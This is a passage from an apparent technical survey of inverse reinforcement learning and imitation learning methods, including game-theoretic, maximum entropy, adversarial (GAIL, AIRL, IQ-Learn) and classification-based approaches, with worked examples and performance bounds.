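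Syed and Schapire solve the game with a multiplicative-weights algorithm. All features begin with equal weight. In each round, the algorithm plans for the current weights, computes the new policy's feature expectations, and multiplies each feature's weight by a factor that gets smaller the more the policy exceeds the expert on that feature. This shifts weight towards features on which the learner falls short of the expert. After T rounds, the learner picks one of the T policies uniformly at random.

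The guarantee holds because each round's policy is the best reply to that round's weights, so its value under them exceeds the expert's by at least v⋆. The weight updates ensure that, averaged over rounds, the reward player does almost as well as with the best fixed weights, with a shortfall proportional to √(log k/T). The final mixture's lead over the expert is therefore at least v⋆ minus that shortfall for any fixed weights, including the true ones. The number of rounds grows with log k instead of k log k. The number of demonstrations needed also falls by a factor of k, because bounding the error feature by feature avoids the conversion to Euclidean length. Syed and Schapire believe that the same saving applies to the projection method.

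They compared the two algorithms in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road:

| Expert | Measure | Expert's driving | Projection | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Speed | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| | Collisions per second | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Slow, aims for cars and grass | Speed | Slow | Slow | Medium |
| | Collisions per second | 2.23 | 2.23 | 0 |
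| | Off-road events per second | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |

Without an expert, the multiplicative-weights algorithm also drove at medium speed with no collisions or off-road events. This behaviour therefore came from the signs of the features, and the bad driver's demonstrations made no difference to these measures.

Prior knowledge can be softer than a list of signs. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, penalise solutions that stray from an initial guess at the expert's costs. When the penalty is zero, the method reduces to the ordinary game. Adding an entropy term to the game leads to maximum entropy and adversarial methods.

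### Faster convergence and cheaper rounds

Zahavy and colleagues noticed that the projection method is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 technique for minimising a convex function over a convex set. The projection method minimises half the squared distance to μᴱ over the polytope of achievable feature expectations. The polytope's corners come from deterministic policies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states, so listing them all is impractical. Frank–Wolfe only needs the corner furthest in a given direction, which a planner can find without listing the others. Applying standard results for Frank–Wolfe removes the logarithmic factor from Abbeel and Ng's bound.

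The 1/ε² factor remains because bad policies from early rounds keep some of their weight in the mixture. Zahavy and colleagues add "away steps", which take weight off the worst policy in the mixture whenever this helps more than moving towards a new one. The number of rounds then grows only with log(1/ε). A tenfold improvement in accuracy now adds a fixed number of rounds, where the old bound allowed a hundredfold increase. That fixed number depends on the shape of the polytope, and Zahavy and colleagues leave open how to bound it from the properties of the MDP. In a 5 by 5 gridworld and a driving simulator, away steps clearly sped up convergence.

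These methods all solve a full planning problem in every round. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) replaces the planner with small simultaneous updates to the policy and the costs, and adds an exploration bonus to handle unknown dynamics. Over K episodes, the total shortfall against the expert grows with √K, plus a term proportional to K that depends on the number of demonstrations. The average shortfall therefore falls with more episodes, but only to a level set by that second term.

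### When a feature is missing

Faster algorithms do not help if the features leave out what the expert cares about. Suppose runs start in A or B with equal probability and the learner's only feature is "changes rooms". The expert's expectation is 0.5, because it moves once when it starts in A and never when it starts in B. A policy that stays in A and leaves B also has an expectation of 0.5. A learner with this policy matches the expert exactly but earns 0.5 on average, while the expert earns 9.5.

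Abbeel and Ng allow for rewards that are not quite linear by loosening their guarantee in proportion to ‖e‖∞, the largest error in the best linear approximation. In Syed and Schapire's version, the allowance is 2‖e‖∞/(1 − γ). No weight on "changes rooms" brings the error below 1, so the allowance is 20. Returns in this task lie between 0 and 10, so every policy satisfies the guarantee.

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies this failure in a corridor of five cells whose rewards rise from left to right. The learner can detect only the middle cell. An optimal expert heads right and then alternates between the last two cells, but a learner that heads left and alternates between the first two matches the expert's feature expectations. A suboptimal demonstration is safer in this case. If the expert alternates between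 the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner may wrongly use the cell on the left instead, but this loses much less reward.

Haug and colleagues measure this danger by the teaching risk, which is the length of the part of the true weight vector that the learner's features don't capture, when the whole vector has length 1. Even if the learner matches the expert perfectly in its own features, the gap can be as large as this risk times the diameter of the set of achievable feature expectations. The bound is often too pessimistic. A learner whose only feature is time in A has the maximum risk of 1, since the true reward depends on B, and the bound for runs from A is 12.7. But time in A and time in B always add up to 10, so matching one matches the other and the gap is zero. Haug and colleagues also found the bound too conservative in their gridworld simulations, although the learner's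 results became more consistent as the risk fell.

An obvious remedy is to add features. Haug and colleagues let the teacher add whichever available feature reduces the risk most, and this worked significantly better than adding features at random. With one feature for every state-action pair, any reward is linear in the features, and the feature expectations become the occupancy measure. But Abbeel and Ng's grid would then need 65,536 features instead of 64, and their bound would require over a thousand times as many demonstrations. Visits to one cell would also give no information about the reward in the next. Arora and Doshi call choosing a shorter list by hand an engineering burden.

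Another reply is to learn the features. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, train a neural network to produce them while the policy is learning. As in the projection method, the reward weights point from the learner's feature expectations to the expert's, but the method compares the expert with the current policy instead of a mixture, and updates the policy with gradient steps instead of a planner. On ten simulated control tasks, with a single demonstration and no record of the expert's actions, it beat its competitors by 16 per cent on average normalised return.

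The best features in these tests came from a network trained to predict the next state. Features from an untrained random network worked well for four-legged robots but poorly on the other tasks. Jain and colleagues expect features that distinguish many kinds of behaviour to be rich enough to express the expert's reward, but they acknowledge that this is not guaranteed. The assumption that the reward is linear in the features therefore needs to be tested on each new task.

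## Maximum entropy and adversarial methods

Many policies can match the same feature expectations. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposes choosing the most random behaviour that fits, since any further regularity would be an assumption that the data do not support. The paper applies this rule to the behaviour of taxi drivers. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) adds a justification from game theory. If an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, the maximum entropy choice minimises the expected log loss.

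### From a constraint to a reward

The version that Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey published in 2010 measures randomness by causal entropy, the discounted sum of the entropies of the agent's action choices:

H(π) = Eπ[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The problem is then to maximise H(π) subject to μ(π) = μᴱ. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to give each feature a multiplier w and maximise

H(π) + w · (μ(π) − μᴱ)

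For fixed w, the last term is constant, and the rest is an entropy bonus plus the expected return under the reward w · φ. This is the soft-optimal expert's problem with α = 1, so the multipliers act as reward weights.

To find the best policy in one state, suppose that Q(s, a) already includes future rewards and entropy bonuses. The agent maximises Σₐ π(a | s)[Q(s, a) − log π(a | s)] over probabilities that sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero makes Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) the same for every action, which gives the softmax policy and the soft Bellman equations:

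π(a | s) = exp[Q(s, a) − V(s)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Ordinary planning uses the highest Q where the soft equations use the log-sum-exp. A planner can solve the soft equations as it would the ordinary ones, by starting with any Q and applying them repeatedly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9 reducing that error tenfold takes at most 22 passes.

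It remains to find weights for which the constraint holds. The gradient is the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the current weights.
2. Compute the feature expectations of the resulting policy.
3. Move the weights a small distance in the direction μᴱ − μ(π).

In the two-room example, suppose the only feature is time spent in B. If each step in B earns a reward of w, the log-odds of choosing the action that leads to B are 0.9w in either room. A learner that starts in A and chooses this action with probability p spends a discounted time of 9p in B. The dawdling expert's discounted time in B is 8.18.

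| Reward for B | Probability of the action leading to B | Learner's time in B | Expert minus learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 3.68 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 6.40 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 7.72 | 0.46 |
| 2.56 | 0.91 | 8.18 | 0 |

The learned policy chooses B with probability 10/11 in both rooms. It therefore tends to leave A promptly and sometimes leaves B, whereas the expert lingered in A and never left B. With one feature for each state-action pair, the constraint would have forced the two policies to agree. If the expert never errs, its total of 9 requires p = 1. No finite reward produces this, so the weight grows without limit unless the designer penalises large weights or stops the algorithm early.

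### What chance does to the 2008 form

The 2008 method assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. When every action has a certain outcome and all runs start in the same state, the softmax policy makes each possible trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its return (with discounting, this holds if the log-probability of each action is discounted too). It is tempting to extend this formula to random environments by multiplying in the transition probabilities:

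P(τ) ∝ exp(return of τ) × Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The maximum entropy formula treats chance outcomes as if the agent could choose them. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the error with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis, in which an agent can take a slow, certain route to a goal worth 1 or a shortcut that leads half the time to a reward of −100. Suppose instead that a sure option gives a reward of 5 and a gamble gives 10 or −100 with equal probability. The formula weights each outcome by its probability times the exponential of its reward, which gives e⁵ ≈ 148 for the sure option and e¹⁰/2 ≈ 11,013 for winning the gamble. It therefore assigns winning a probability of 98.7 per cent, although no policy can win more than half the time. The causal form compares the Q-values of the two options, 5 and −45, and almost never gambles.

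The same error distorts inference. An expert who values the prize at 10 will sensibly take the sure 5, but the trajectory formula gives that choice a probability above one half only if the prize is worth less than about 5.7. The error arises because the entropy of a whole trajectory includes the entropy of the environment's transitions, so maximising it favours uncertain outcomes as well as varied choices, whereas causal entropy includes only the entropy of the choices. For random transitions, *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) corrects the trajectory formula by replacing rewards with soft Q-functions.

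### Likelihood and the min-max game

The softmax policy gives every demonstrated action a probability, so a learner can also choose the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. Up to a constant, the expected log-likelihood is the expert's expected return minus the soft value of the starting state, so raising it means making the demonstrated behaviour better relative to the agent's alternatives. For a linear reward, Gleave and Toyer show that the gradient is again expert features minus learner features, and *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves that the two problems are duals. The reward can also be a neural network, although the feature-matching argument no longer applies. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) use a one-step version with prompts as states and responses as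 actions.

Gleave and Toyer's derivation averages over the expert's true distribution, and they note that a finite sample need not follow the true transition probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out exactly what changes. They compare maximum likelihood with the min-max problem

min over r of max over π of [ J(π) + αH(π) − the demonstrations' average return ]

where r is the reward in both returns. Write J⋆ for the highest achievable return plus entropy bonus. For a soft-optimal policy, α log π(a | s) equals r(s, a) plus the average value of the next state, minus V(s). Adding this up along a trajectory of fixed length, without discounting, cancels most of the values and leaves

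−α Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = J⋆ − Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + luck

Here "luck" is the value of the state that occurred minus the value expected beforehand, summed over the starting state and every transition. It averages to zero over the expert's true distribution, so the two methods agree with unlimited data. If the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, luck is zero on every trajectory, so the methods also agree on finite data.

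Min-max and maximum likelihood learners differ in the earlier case of three demonstrations that all happen to start in A. When half of all runs start in each room, a softmax learner spends a discounted time of 0.5 + 9p in B. The expert's time in B is 9 in the demonstrations, so the min-max learner matches it with p = 17/18 and takes a wrong action once in 18 choices, although the expert never did. Maximum likelihood pushes p towards 1, because the likelihood depends only on the choices made from the observed starting states, which were all correct. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when only the starting state is random, maximum likelihood is the min-max problem with the observed starting frequencies in place of the true ones.

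The min-max objective is always convex in the reward, because it is a maximum of linear functions, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The likelihood objective can lose this convexity when transitions are random, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove with a two-step task. From state x, action a always leads to state y, while action b leads to x or y with equal probability. On the second step, action a gives a reward of θₓ in x or θᵧ in y, and b gives no reward. The only demonstration takes b, reaches y and then takes a.

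| θₓ | θᵧ | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.29 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.64 |
| −4 | 2 | 1.48 |

The middle row is halfway between the other two, yet its loss is higher than both, which is impossible for a convex function. A high θᵧ explains the second choice but makes the first hard to explain, since a was the surer way to y. It is unclear whether any efficient algorithm can always solve the likelihood problem under random dynamics. The min-max form avoids this difficulty, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 1/n rates apply to it. However, chance outcomes in the demonstrations can then affect the learned reward.

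Their analysis also shows that behaviour cloning, which fits a class of policies by maximum likelihood, is equivalent to min-max IRL with rewards of the form α log π(a | s), even on finite data with random transitions. Under such a reward every soft state value is zero, so the agent has no reason to plan ahead. The advantage of IRL over cloning therefore comes from restricting the rewards.

### Estimating the gradient from samples

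Solving the soft Bellman equations at every gradient step is impractical for a robot with continuous states and unknown dynamics. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates the learner's half of the gradient from samples instead. It assumes deterministic dynamics, so that trajectory probabilities are proportional to exp(return). Each round has four steps:

1. Draw trajectories from a sampling policy q.
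2. Weight each one by exp(return)/q(τ), where q(τ) is its probability under q.
3. Update the reward parameters, using the weighted average in place of the soft-optimal policy's expectation.
4. Improve q with a few steps of reinforcement learning on the new reward plus an entropy bonus.

The weights correct for the difference between q and the soft-optimal policy. If two trajectories have equal returns but q produces one of them twice as often, each sample of that trajectory counts half as much. The policy q does not have to be optimal, but it must produce high-return trajectories often enough, or a few very large weights will dominate the average. According to Gleave and Toyer, the method needed several additions to work in practice, including a sampling distribution that mixed q with an approximation of the expert's trajectories.

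### A classifier as the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a learner that only wants to imitate should recover a reward at all. They write the problem in terms of costs, which are negative rewards, and add a convex penalty ψ on the cost function. Running IRL with this penalty and then planning with the result yields the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρπ − ρᴱ) − H(π)

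where ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ, a function that here measures the mismatch between the two occupancy measures. The choice of ψ determines the algorithm. Allowing only costs that are linear in the features, with weights of length at most 1, gives an entropy-regularised version of Abbeel and Ng's method. Requiring weights that are non-negative and sum to 1 gives one of Syed and Schapire's. With no penalty the learner must match the expert's occupancy exactly, which is unworkable with a finite sample. Most state-action pairs in a large task will be missing from the demonstrations, and the learner would have to avoid them all.

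Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a penalty for which the mismatch is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how well an ideal classifier can tell two distributions apart. The learner and the classifier, called the discriminator, train in alternation:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Train the discriminator to output D(s, a), the probability that a pair came from the learner and not the expert.
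3. Improve the policy by a small reinforcement-learning step, with −log D(s, a) as the reward.

Suppose the two-room learner starts in A and at first chooses every action by tossing a coin, and that the discriminator is ideal. D then equals the learner's occupancy divided by the combined occupancy of the learner and the expert.

| Room and action | Expert's occupancy | Learner's occupancy | D | Reward, −log D |
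|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 2.75 | 1 | 0 |
| A, go | 1 | 2.75 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| B, stay | 9 | 2.25 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| B, go | 0 | 2.25 | 1 | 0 |

With these rewards, the learner learns to go to B and stay there. Once it matches the expert, D is 1/2 for both of the expert's state-action pairs, so "go in A" and "stay in B" both have a reward of 0.69. The policy still favours B, but the reward no longer does. GAIL's useful output is therefore the policy, because the final discriminator is a poor guide to what the expert wants.

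Ho and Ermon tested GAIL in 2016 on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder physics simulations, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while behavioural cloning never passed 60 per cent. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a reaching task. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert had taken.

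Those results are now mainly of historical interest, and some tasks of this kind were easier than they looked. Many simulations end a run when the robot falls. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that a constant positive reward until the run ends produces seemingly competent behaviour on Hopper, a one-legged robot that Ho and Ermon also used. GAIL's reward is never negative, so it encourages staying upright whatever the discriminator has learned. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on fixed-length tasks, which remove this advantage.

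### Getting a reward back out

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2018, builds the reward into the discriminator. Here D is the probability that a pair came from the expert, and it must take the form

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)]

The policy π is known, so training the discriminator changes only f. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The policy step is therefore ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with f as the reward. An earlier adversarial version of guided cost learning classified whole trajectories and performed poorly, so AIRL classifies single state-action pairs instead.

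If training reaches the ideal solution, the policy equals the expert's and D is 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL. But D can equal 1/2 only if f(s, a) = log πᴱ(a | s), so f retains information that GAIL's discriminator loses. For the soft-optimal expert in the two rooms at α = 1, f is the no-foresight reward found earlier, −0.34 for the better action and −1.24 for the worse one. To separate what the expert values from how the expert gets it, AIRL writes f as

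f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is meant to be the reward and h a shaping potential. In the two rooms, g(A) = 0, g(B) = 1, h(A) = 12.41 and h(B) = 13.41 reproduce every value of f, and g is then the true reward. AIRL's claim to learn transferable rewards depends on this separation, which requires a reward that depends only on the state, deterministic dynamics and a further condition on which states are reachable from one another.

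AIRL is only loosely connected to maximum causal entropy IRL, although *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) describes it as derived from that method. Gleave and Toyer prove that the discriminator's gradient matches the maximum entropy gradient in undiscounted, deterministic tasks when f is already a soft advantage function and π is its soft-optimal policy. Nothing guarantees that f has this form during training, or that training reaches the ideal solution. They regard the result as an intuition for why AIRL often works, and note that researchers routinely apply AIRL to discounted tasks.

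IQ-Learn, introduced by Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues in 2021, removes the contest between policy and discriminator by learning a single soft Q-function. Any Q determines a policy, exp[Q(s, a) − V(s)], and the soft Bellman equation can be solved for the reward that makes this policy optimal:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Substituting this into the min-max problem eliminates the inner maximisation, because the best policy for r is known as soon as Q is. With α = 1 and no penalty on the reward, the objective becomes

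min over Q of E[V(s₀)] − Eᴱ[ Σₜ γᵗ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁)) ]

This is convex in Q, and a learner can estimate it from recorded transitions. But if the starting states also come from the demonstrations, the values cancel along each trajectory and leave Σₜ γᵗ[V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)], the discounted negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which is the behaviour cloning loss. IQ-Learn therefore adds a penalty on the implied reward, which makes the objective depend on the environment's dynamics again. Training is simpler without an adversary, but the choice of penalty matters as much as it does in GAIL.

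### How rich a reward class the data can support

A discriminator that separates the learner from a few recorded runs may be relying on chance features of those runs. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for a version of GAIL in which the adversary picks a reward from a class R. It defines the R-distance between two policies, d(π, π′), as the largest difference in their long-run average reward per step under any reward in R. Its theorem bounds the learner's R-distance to the expert, although training minimises the distance to the demonstrations.

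Suppose there are n demonstrations of T steps each, every reward in R lies between −B and B, and training comes within ε of the smallest possible distance to the demonstrations. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

d(πᴱ, π̂) − min over π of d(πᴱ, π) ≤ C·B·( √[log N(R) / m] + √[log(1/δ) / m] ) + ε, with m = nT/ζ

where C is a constant. The covering number N(R) measures the size of the class. It is the number of rewards needed for every reward in R to lie within 1/√m of one of them. The factor ζ corrects for the fact that successive steps of a run are not independent. The proof cuts each run into blocks long enough that every second block is nearly independent of the others, and then treats the blocks as separate samples. For this to work, the expert's behaviour must have settled into a steady pattern and must forget its past exponentially fast.

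For rewards linear in q fixed features, log N(R) is roughly proportional to q, so reaching the same error with four times as many features takes about four times as much data. For a neural network with D layers of width d and suitably limited weights, log N(R) is roughly proportional to d²D instead.

The size of the class R matters because a discriminator from a very large class can memorise the demonstrations. Suppose states are continuous, and R contains a reward of 1 for every state-action pair in the demonstrations and −1 for every other pair. The recorded runs earn 1 per step, but a new run by the same expert earns −1 per step because it will almost surely never repeat a recorded pair exactly. The distance between the expert and its own demonstrations is then 2, the largest possible value when B = 1, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. This discriminator penalises a learner even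 for doing exactly what the expert would do in an unrecorded state. N(R) is infinite for a class that can memorise any set of demonstrations in this way, so the bound gives no guarantee.

A reward class R that is too small has the opposite problem. If its only feature is "changes rooms", for example, it cannot distinguish sitting in A from sitting in B. Chen and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off in which R must be rich enough to distinguish bad policies from good ones but small enough for the data to constrain it. The R-distance limits the loss under the expert's true reward only if that reward belongs to R.

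Long-run averages also hide short-run mistakes. A learner who starts in A and tosses a coin until it reaches B has the same long-run average as an expert who goes there at once, although its discounted return is lower. ε may also be large, because the bound assumes that training has nearly solved the min-max problem. Chen and colleagues' convergence theorem covers only rewards linear in fixed features. It guarantees convergence to a stationary point, where the gradients vanish, but this point need not be close to the best solution. In their experiments on three control tasks, neural-network rewards slightly outperformed linear ones, but training was less stable and slower to converge.

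## Turning imitation and reward recovery into classification

GAIL and AIRL use a classifier as a discriminator, but behaviour cloning uses one more directly, to predict the expert's action in each state. Good off-the-shelf tools exist for this kind of classification. The remaining questions are how much return is lost when the classifier is slightly inaccurate, and whether a reward can be extracted from it.

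### From classification error to performance gap

In 2010, Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, bounded this loss for tasks of H steps without discounting. The reward depends only on the state and lies between 0 and R_max, but it need not be linear in any known features. The learner trains one classifier for each time step. At every step, the classifier's action differs from the expert's with probability at most ε, averaged over the states the expert visits at that step. The performance gap then satisfies two bounds:

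J(πᴱ) − J(π̂) ≤ 2√ε H² R_max for any expert

J(πᴱ) − J(π̂) ≤ 4ε H³ R_max + Δ, where Δ is the expert's own shortfall from the optimum

Proving them is difficult because ε bounds the classifier's error in the expert's states, while the classifier has to act in whatever states its own choices lead to. The expert may also act at random, whereas the classifier always picks the same action in a given state at a given step. Syed and Schapire relate the two through an intermediate policy. For a chosen threshold η, a state is clear if the expert takes the classifier's action there with probability at least 1 − η. At most a fraction ε/η of the expert's states at any step can be unclear, or the classifier's error would exceed ε. The intermediate policy copies the expert in clear states and the classifier in unclear ones.

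The expert reaches an unclear state during a run with probability at most Hε/η. A run's total reward is at most H·R_max, so switching from the expert to the intermediate policy reduces expected reward by at most (ε/η)H²R_max. The intermediate policy takes the classifier's action with probability at least 1 − η at every step, so switching to the classifier reduces it by at most another ηH²R_max. The sum of these two bounds is smallest at η = √ε, which gives the first bound.

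For a good expert, the last step can be tighter. With probability at least 1 − ηH, the intermediate policy makes the classifier's choices for the whole run. In the remaining runs, it can at best match an optimal policy. So if the optimum is only slightly better than the intermediate policy, the classifier's policy can't be much worse than the intermediate one. Setting η = 1/(2H) gives the second bound. Syed and Schapire concluded that good experts are easier to imitate, because halving the bound requires halving the classification error rather than quartering it.

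The square root is avoidable for every expert, so that conclusion is weaker than it looks. If a run by the expert agrees with the classifier at all H steps, the classifier is at least as likely as the expert to produce that run. The expert's run contains a disagreement with probability at most εH, and such a run earns a total reward of at most H·R_max. The gap is therefore at most εH²R_max, which is smaller than either of the other bounds. In *Learning from Demonstrations* (2013), Piot, Geist and Pietquin proved a similar result for discounted tasks. When the training states follow the expert's long-run distribution, their bound is 2ε/(1 − γ)² times the largest absolute reward, where 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon.

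Suppose runs in the two rooms last 11 steps, one in a hundred starts in A, and the classifier always chooses "stay". Its error is 1 per cent on the first step and zero afterwards, since the expert is in B by then. It loses all 10 points in each run from A, so on average it scores 0.1 points less than the expert.

| Bound on the gap | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| εH²R_max | 1.2 |
| 2√ε H²R_max | 24.2 |
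| 4εH³R_max + Δ | 53.2 |

No policy can lose more than 11 points here, so only the bound in the first row is informative. The other two become informative only when ε is below 1/(4H²), or about 0.2 per cent for 11 steps. All three bounds include the square of the horizon because they allow for a single mistake ruining the rest of the run.

Classification error can also overstate how much worse the imitator performs than the expert. Syed and Schapire describe an optimal expert who chooses between two equally good actions with equal probability in every state. A classifier that always picks the same one is wrong half the time but earns the same expected reward as the expert.

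### Classifying whole plans

A next-action classifier does not represent where actions lead. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) instead treats the whole map as the input and the whole plan as the label. This is structured classification, in which the label consists of many coordinated decisions. There are far too many plans to score one by one, but if a plan's score is its return under a reward w · φ, an ordinary planner can find the highest-scoring one.

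Training asks the expert's plan to beat every alternative by a margin that grows with how wrong the alternative is. A loss L(π) measures the wrongness, for example by counting the states a plan visits that the expert did not. For one map, the simplest version of the objective is

max over π of [ w · μ(π) + L(π) ] − w · μᴱ + (λ/2)‖w‖²

and with several maps the learner averages the first two terms. The zero reward, which explains every behaviour, no longer passes, because it gives the expert's plan no lead over bad ones. The objective is convex but has kinks, so the method takes subgradient steps, which generalise gradient steps to such functions:

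1. Plan with the current reward plus the loss, so that mistakes earn a bonus.
2. Compute the feature totals μ(π) of the resulting plan.
3. Replace w by w − step size × [μ(π) − μᴱ + λw].

In the two-room example, the only feature is time in B, and each action that differs from the expert's has a loss of 1, discounted like a reward. The agent starts in A, with w = 0, a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0. The planner receives the loss as a bonus, so it first chooses to stay in A forever. Its time in B is 0 against the expert's 9, and w rises to 0.9. Staying in A is still worth 10 with the bonus, while the expert's plan is worth 8.1, so w rises again to 1.8. The expert's plan is now worth 16.2, more than any alternative, and learning stops. A reward of 0.9 would already have produced the right behaviour without the bonus, so the second update only adds margin.

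With a constant step size, the weights approach a neighbourhood of the best solution at a geometric rate. If the step size at iteration t is proportional to 1/t, the weights converge to the best solution itself, but more slowly. Ratliff and colleagues also give a guarantee for a learner that sees n maps one after another and must plan on each before seeing the expert's plan. If some weight vector w⋆ gives the expert's plan its full margin on every map, the total loss grows no faster than ‖w⋆‖√(n(1 + log n)), up to a constant. The average loss per map therefore tends to zero, at a rate that does not depend on the size of the maps. The guarantee concerns how well the learner matches the expert's plans on new maps. Because it does not assume that the expert has a reward, it does not show that the learner can recover one.

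They tested the method on route planning for outdoor robots. Trained on a single example path along a road in a satellite image, the planner followed roads in a new part of the image. When the example kept to the trees, so did the planner. On a second map, made from laser readings, they also trained a next-action classifier, which predicted 70 to 85 per cent of moves correctly but produced poor paths. If mistakes were independent, a classifier with 80 per cent accuracy would get ten moves in a row right only 11 per cent of the time. The planner also did better with the learned costs than with costs based on hand-labelled regions, even though the person who labelled them had already seen the learned cost maps.

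### Scores that are Q-functions

Maximum margin planning still solves a planning problem at every update. In 2012, Klein, Geist and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, found a way to train on single actions while also recovering a reward. Many classifiers score each label and choose the one with the highest score. If the score is the expert's Q-function under some reward, the classifier chooses the best action under that reward, assuming the expert chooses every later action.

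For a reward θ · φ(s), the expert's Q-function is linear in the same weights:

Q(s, a) = θ · μᴱ(s, a), where μᴱ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, then follow πᴱ ]

The algorithm, SCIRL, estimates these feature expectations, uses them as the classifier's inputs and trains the classifier to pick the expert's actions. The classifier's weights θ are then the weights of the reward. Estimating μᴱ means evaluating one fixed policy, which is much easier than finding an optimal policy for each candidate reward.

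With "in A" and "in B" as features, the expert who goes to B and stays there has these feature expectations:

| Room and action | Time in A | Time in B |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| A, go | 1 | 9 |
| B, stay | 0 | 10 |
| B, go | 0.9 | 9.1 |

In both rooms, the expert's action scores 0.9(θ_B − θ_A) higher than the other action, so the classifier is correct in both whenever θ_B exceeds θ_A. What it learns in one room therefore applies to the other. A plain classifier with separate scores for each room would have to learn each room independently.

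Klein and colleagues prove that the expert is nearly optimal under the learned reward R:

0 ≤ E[ V⋆(s) − Vᴱ(s) ] ≤ C/(1 − γ) × [ ε_Q + 2γε‖R‖∞/(1 − γ) ]

The average is over the expert's long-run distribution of states, ε is the classification error, and ε_Q measures the error in the estimated Q-function. The coefficient C compares the states other policies could reach with those the expert visits. The proof bounds how much one step of better planning could add to the expert's value, then sums such improvements over the discounted future.

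Both values in this bound use the learned reward, so the zero reward satisfies it trivially. Klein and colleagues answer that zero weights would make the classifier's choices no better than guesses, with the worst possible error, so training is very unlikely to return them. C is a more serious weakness. In the long run the two-room expert is always in B, while another policy could return to A. C is then infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, even though SCIRL gets the right answer.

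Demonstrations also contain no examples of the actions the expert avoids. For these, the paper proposes a heuristic that its theory does not cover. It treats a wrong action as a one-step delay during which no features accumulate, so the estimate for a wrong action is γ times the estimate for the expert's. If every demonstration starts in B, this gives (0, 9) for leaving B. The smallest weights that give the expert's action a lead of 1 are then (0, 1), which is the true reward, and a planner using them would leave A even though no demonstration includes A. But the heuristic tends to reward whatever the expert passes through. If there are also demonstrations from A, the smallest suitable weights are (0.12, 1.10), so A gets a positive reward although the expert left it at once.

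The heuristic worked well in a highway driving simulator with 729 features. The comparison averaged performance over all states equally, including those the expert seldom visits. With about 100 recorded transitions, SCIRL matched Abbeel and Ng's projection method, which had the exact model, and both came close to the expert. One SCIRL run was roughly a hundred times faster than 70 rounds of projection. A plain classifier trained on 400 transitions did worse than SCIRL trained on about ten. However, turning SCIRL's reward into a policy still required solving the driving task once, a step the plain classifier did not benefit from.

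### Is the reward worth estimating?

Piot and colleagues, who had all three helped to invent SCIRL, compared its bound with their own bound for plain classification and concluded that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors. The two bounds are not fully comparable, because the classification bound concerns the expert's true reward and SCIRL's concerns the learned one. Their experiments were more favourable to IRL. They generated 100 random MDPs with 50 to 100 states, gave each learner one expert trajectory of 50 to 500 steps, and tried three kinds of true reward.

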